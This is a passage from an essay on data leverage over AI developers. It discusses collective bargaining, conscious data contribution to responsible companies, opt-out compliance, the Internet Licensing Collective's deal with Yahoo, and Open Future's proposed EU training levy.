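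Anthropic's deal suggests the opposite. Some publishers had blocked its crawlers to force it to negotiate, and it eventually paid one. The blocking may not have been the reason, since Anthropic was also preparing to go public. Still, the kind of data it bought matters, because a model can write any number of articles about an election but can't produce the latest figures without a source. Contributors probably have the most power when they hold live information or records that exist nowhere else, such as the hospital notes in the first section.

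In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that whole industries bargain collectively with AI developers. They reason that competition pushes a product's price towards the cost of one more copy, which for information is nearly zero, so journalists and researchers who compete with one another will be paid very little, however useful their work is. Joint organisations could negotiate both payment and what developers may do with the finished model, so a deal could include a purpose restriction. Because rivals who agree on terms may break competition law, Vincent, Prewitt and Li ask regulators to say which arrangements are safe. The paper doesn't test the proposal, and collective bargaining doesn't remove the problem of substitutes, since a union of illustrators would still be bargaining with companies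 that already have billions of pictures.

### Reserving data for responsible developers

Contributors could also choose developers by their conduct. Vincent and Hecht (2021) simulated users who give their data to a small competitor whose values they prefer, in *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?* They trained models on four tasks: recommending films, recommending Pinterest images, classifying pictures and classifying text. If 20% of users contributed, the small company got at least 80% of the way to the performance it would have had with everybody's data. In some cases, it got halfway there with data from 5% of users.

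Giving data to a newcomer works better than withholding it from a large company, because a company benefits most from the first data it receives and a large one is hardly affected by losing a little. Contributors also don't have to delete anything or leave a service. But these results come from small models. A newcomer in language models also needs enormous computing power, which contributors can't donate in the same way.

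The worry is that such restrictions bind only the developers who obey them. If a careful company leaves out all the data that contributors have restricted and a careless one uses it anyway, contributors may help the company they trust least. Nobody seems to have measured the careful company's disadvantage directly, but Fan and colleagues found only a small data compliance gap, which suggests that the disadvantage is modest for now.

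The disadvantage also depends on whether contributors refuse every company or let the careful one use their data, and on whether the careless company can get the data.

| Data and terms | Careful developer | Developer who ignores refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Public page, closed to all | Goes without | Takes it |
| Public page, open to the careful developer only | Gets it | Takes it |
| Private records, open to the careful developer only | Gets them | Goes without |

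A developer that respects data owners' wishes is at a disadvantage only when an owner puts data on the open web and refuses all developers, since others may ignore the refusal and take the data anyway. Giving the careful developer permission by name removes that disadvantage, and sharing private data with it can give it an advantage. A photographer who wants to reward good conduct should therefore name the companies she accepts instead of blocking every crawler.

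Deciding which developers count as responsible is still a problem. Anthropic's training crawler obeyed robots.txt in the tests described earlier, yet Reddit accuses the company of ignoring its refusals. A company might also follow every site's crawling rules and still sell its model for purposes the photographer dislikes.

Large legal penalties, on the scale of Anthropic's settlement over pirated books, could help by making it expensive to ignore refusals.

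### Payment instead of refusal

Collective payment schemes try to avoid separate negotiations. The group behind Really Simple Licensing, a machine-readable licence format, is now called the Internet Licensing Collective and sells one licence for the work of all its members. It has more than 3,000 members, all media brands and publishers, according to *非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー* (久遠, 2026). Yahoo became the collective's first customer in November 2026, licensing the work for its AI search engine, Scout.

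Yahoo's fee depends on revenue, and the percentage rises as a licensee grows, so a newcomer can start cheaply, as co-founder Doug Leeds explained to Guaglione (2026) in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*. The collective divides the money according to how an answer uses the content and whether it credits the publisher. Using an article only to check a fact might earn the publisher less, according to the extract in Deck (2026), *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*. The consultancy Mather Economics estimated that collective licensing could pay publishers 15–35% of AI companies' revenue. There is little evidence yet that it will, because Yahoo is the only licensee and its fee is secret.

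Open Future proposes a compulsory levy on anyone who sells access in the EU to a model trained on publicly available content, wherever the training took place. Sellers would pay a percentage of that revenue into a single fund, and in return content owners could no longer opt out of such training. Most of the money would go to creators and rights holders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers, and a fixed part would support libraries, archives, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters. Research and the free release of open-source models would be exempt.

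Open Future hasn't set a rate. At an illustrative rate of 2%, a start-up with €1 million of EU revenue would pay €20,000 and a company with €5 billion would pay €100 million. Both could train on the same public text. That would help newcomers much more than flat fees do, and it would pay small contributors whom no developer would approach.

| Scheme | Who pays | What it covers | Can a contributor still refuse? |
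|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Licensing Collective | Companies that choose to join | AI search, in Yahoo's case | Yes, for particular content or companies |
| DPCMO | Search engines, under interim deals | Extracts in search results | Through the group |
| ProRata | ProRata, from advertising | Answers built on licensed articles | Yes, by not joining |
| Open Future's levy | Everyone who sells model access in the EU | Training on public content | Only by closing off access |

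The levy would leave retrieval to separate deals, and Kelly sees the money moving toward those deals. So models could still differ in their access to the latest news, and the companies that can pay for it would keep their advantage.

Developers have reason to like the idea, because a known percentage is easier to plan for than lawsuits and millions of separate opt-outs. Mistral called for a European levy earlier in 2026, and Open Future consulted the company while writing the proposal.

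Contributors who care about something other than money lose out. A writer who didn't want her public essays to train a military model would be paid but would lose her legal right to refuse. Te Hiku Media could keep control of its Māori recordings only by putting them behind a login or a similar barrier, which would make them harder for tribal members who live far away to access. The hospital could still set terms because its notes were never public.
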